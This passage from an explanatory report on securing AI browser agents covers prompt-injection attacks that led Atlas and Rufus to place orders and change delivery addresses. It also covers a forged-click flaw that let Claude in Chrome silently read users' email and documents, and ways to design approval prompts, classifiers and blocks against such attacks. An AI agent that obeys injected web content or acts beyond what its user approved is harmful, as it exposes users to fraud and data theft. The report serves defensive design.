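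When the user does want something from Amazon, the shop is in a better position to check. Amazon could require customers to use an app on their phone to confirm any order to a new address, since a hijacked browser can't operate that app. This would cover orders placed by Atlas, Rufus or a thief with the customer's password. It would annoy people sending presents, so Amazon might require it only for expensive orders.

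Atlas also changed the delivery address without resistance. Even if Rufus had refused, the new address might have stayed in the account for the customer's next order. A gate on the last step of a purchase gives little protection against damage done in earlier steps.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report in February. SecurityWeek explains that there is no easy patch because the product is designed to read web content and act on it across several sites. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. The attacks were on Atlas, so they don't show whether its successors have the same weaknesses.

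### What an approval request has to show

The firm could require an employee to approve each payment the agent makes, but the employee can only catch a bad payment if the request shows what is wrong with it. "Pay the invoice from Hartley's?" doesn't show that the attacker has changed the account number. A good request would show the payee, the account, the amount and where each came from, with a prominent warning if the account isn't in the supplier register.

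Ordinary software should fill in this information from the tool call itself, because if the model writes the request, an injected instruction could make it describe a suspicious payment as routine. The software should also run only the exact call that the employee approved, so that changing the amount afterwards would require another approval.

The software would have to work out what request a click on a web page will send, as COBRA's proxy does, or at least show the address behind the button.

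The software also has to check that a person gave the approval. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude in Chrome. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click came from the user. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, because Claude would then read the data silently.

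This attack doesn't require a prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injection would still be exposed. Any approval that arrives through a channel the attacker can write to, such as a chat window or a web page, is vulnerable in the same way. An approval in the bank's own app would avoid the problem.

### How many questions people can answer

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after too many of them. Direct evidence of it among users of browser agents is hard to find. The companies' injection tests measure whether the model resists an attack, not how often a busy user would approve one. Anthropic's move to automatic approval suggests that constant approval requests were a burden, but its announcement includes no figures on what users approved or refused.

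Asking an employee to approve every action is a poor plan. Suppose the firm's agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and takes 20 actions for each. The employee would get 20,000 requests a month and, at five seconds each, spend about 28 hours answering them. If 10 of those actions would send money to an attacker, the employee would see 1,999 harmless requests for every harmful one and would probably not read each one carefully.

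If the gate required confirmation only for payments to accounts outside the register, the employee might get 30 prompts a month, including the 10 fraudulent ones. The employee would have time to phone each supplier on a known number. A third of the calls would uncover a fraud, which would give the employee a strong reason to keep making them.

A classifier can also reduce the number of confirmation prompts by approving routine actions automatically, as Anthropic's does. This is sensible for clicks that open a page or sort a list, but riskier for payments, since the user has no chance to notice an attack that the classifier missed. The firm could let the classifier approve the clicks and still require a person to approve any payment to a new account.

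### When to block an action outright

A fixed block works best for actions the agent never needs. An agent that collects invoices from web portals has no reason to open a password manager or read unrelated files on the employee's computer. Asking for permission would only give the employee a chance to say yes by mistake. Perplexity's block on local files is a good example, though it would hinder someone who wanted Comet to upload a document from their computer.

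A block is also better than a prompt when the user couldn't give an informed answer. For example, few employees could judge whether an agent should run a piece of code on an open web page. Zenity reports that Claude in Chrome has a tool that does this, and that Zenity's researchers turned the tool against the user. A developer could leave out such a tool or limit it to a few fixed operations checked in advance.

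A confirmation prompt makes sense when the action is sometimes legitimate and the user knows something the software doesn't. The employee can find out whether Hartley's has really changed banks, and a rule that blocked every new account would eventually stop the firm from paying its suppliers.

A confirmation prompt can also cover several agents if it is built into a separate program. 1Password's "Ask before filling" setting is in the password manager, so it applies whichever agent requests the password. If the invoice firm's bank requires an employee to confirm each new payee in the bank's own app, that check covers the browser agent, any assistant on the bank's website and any agent the firm buys later.
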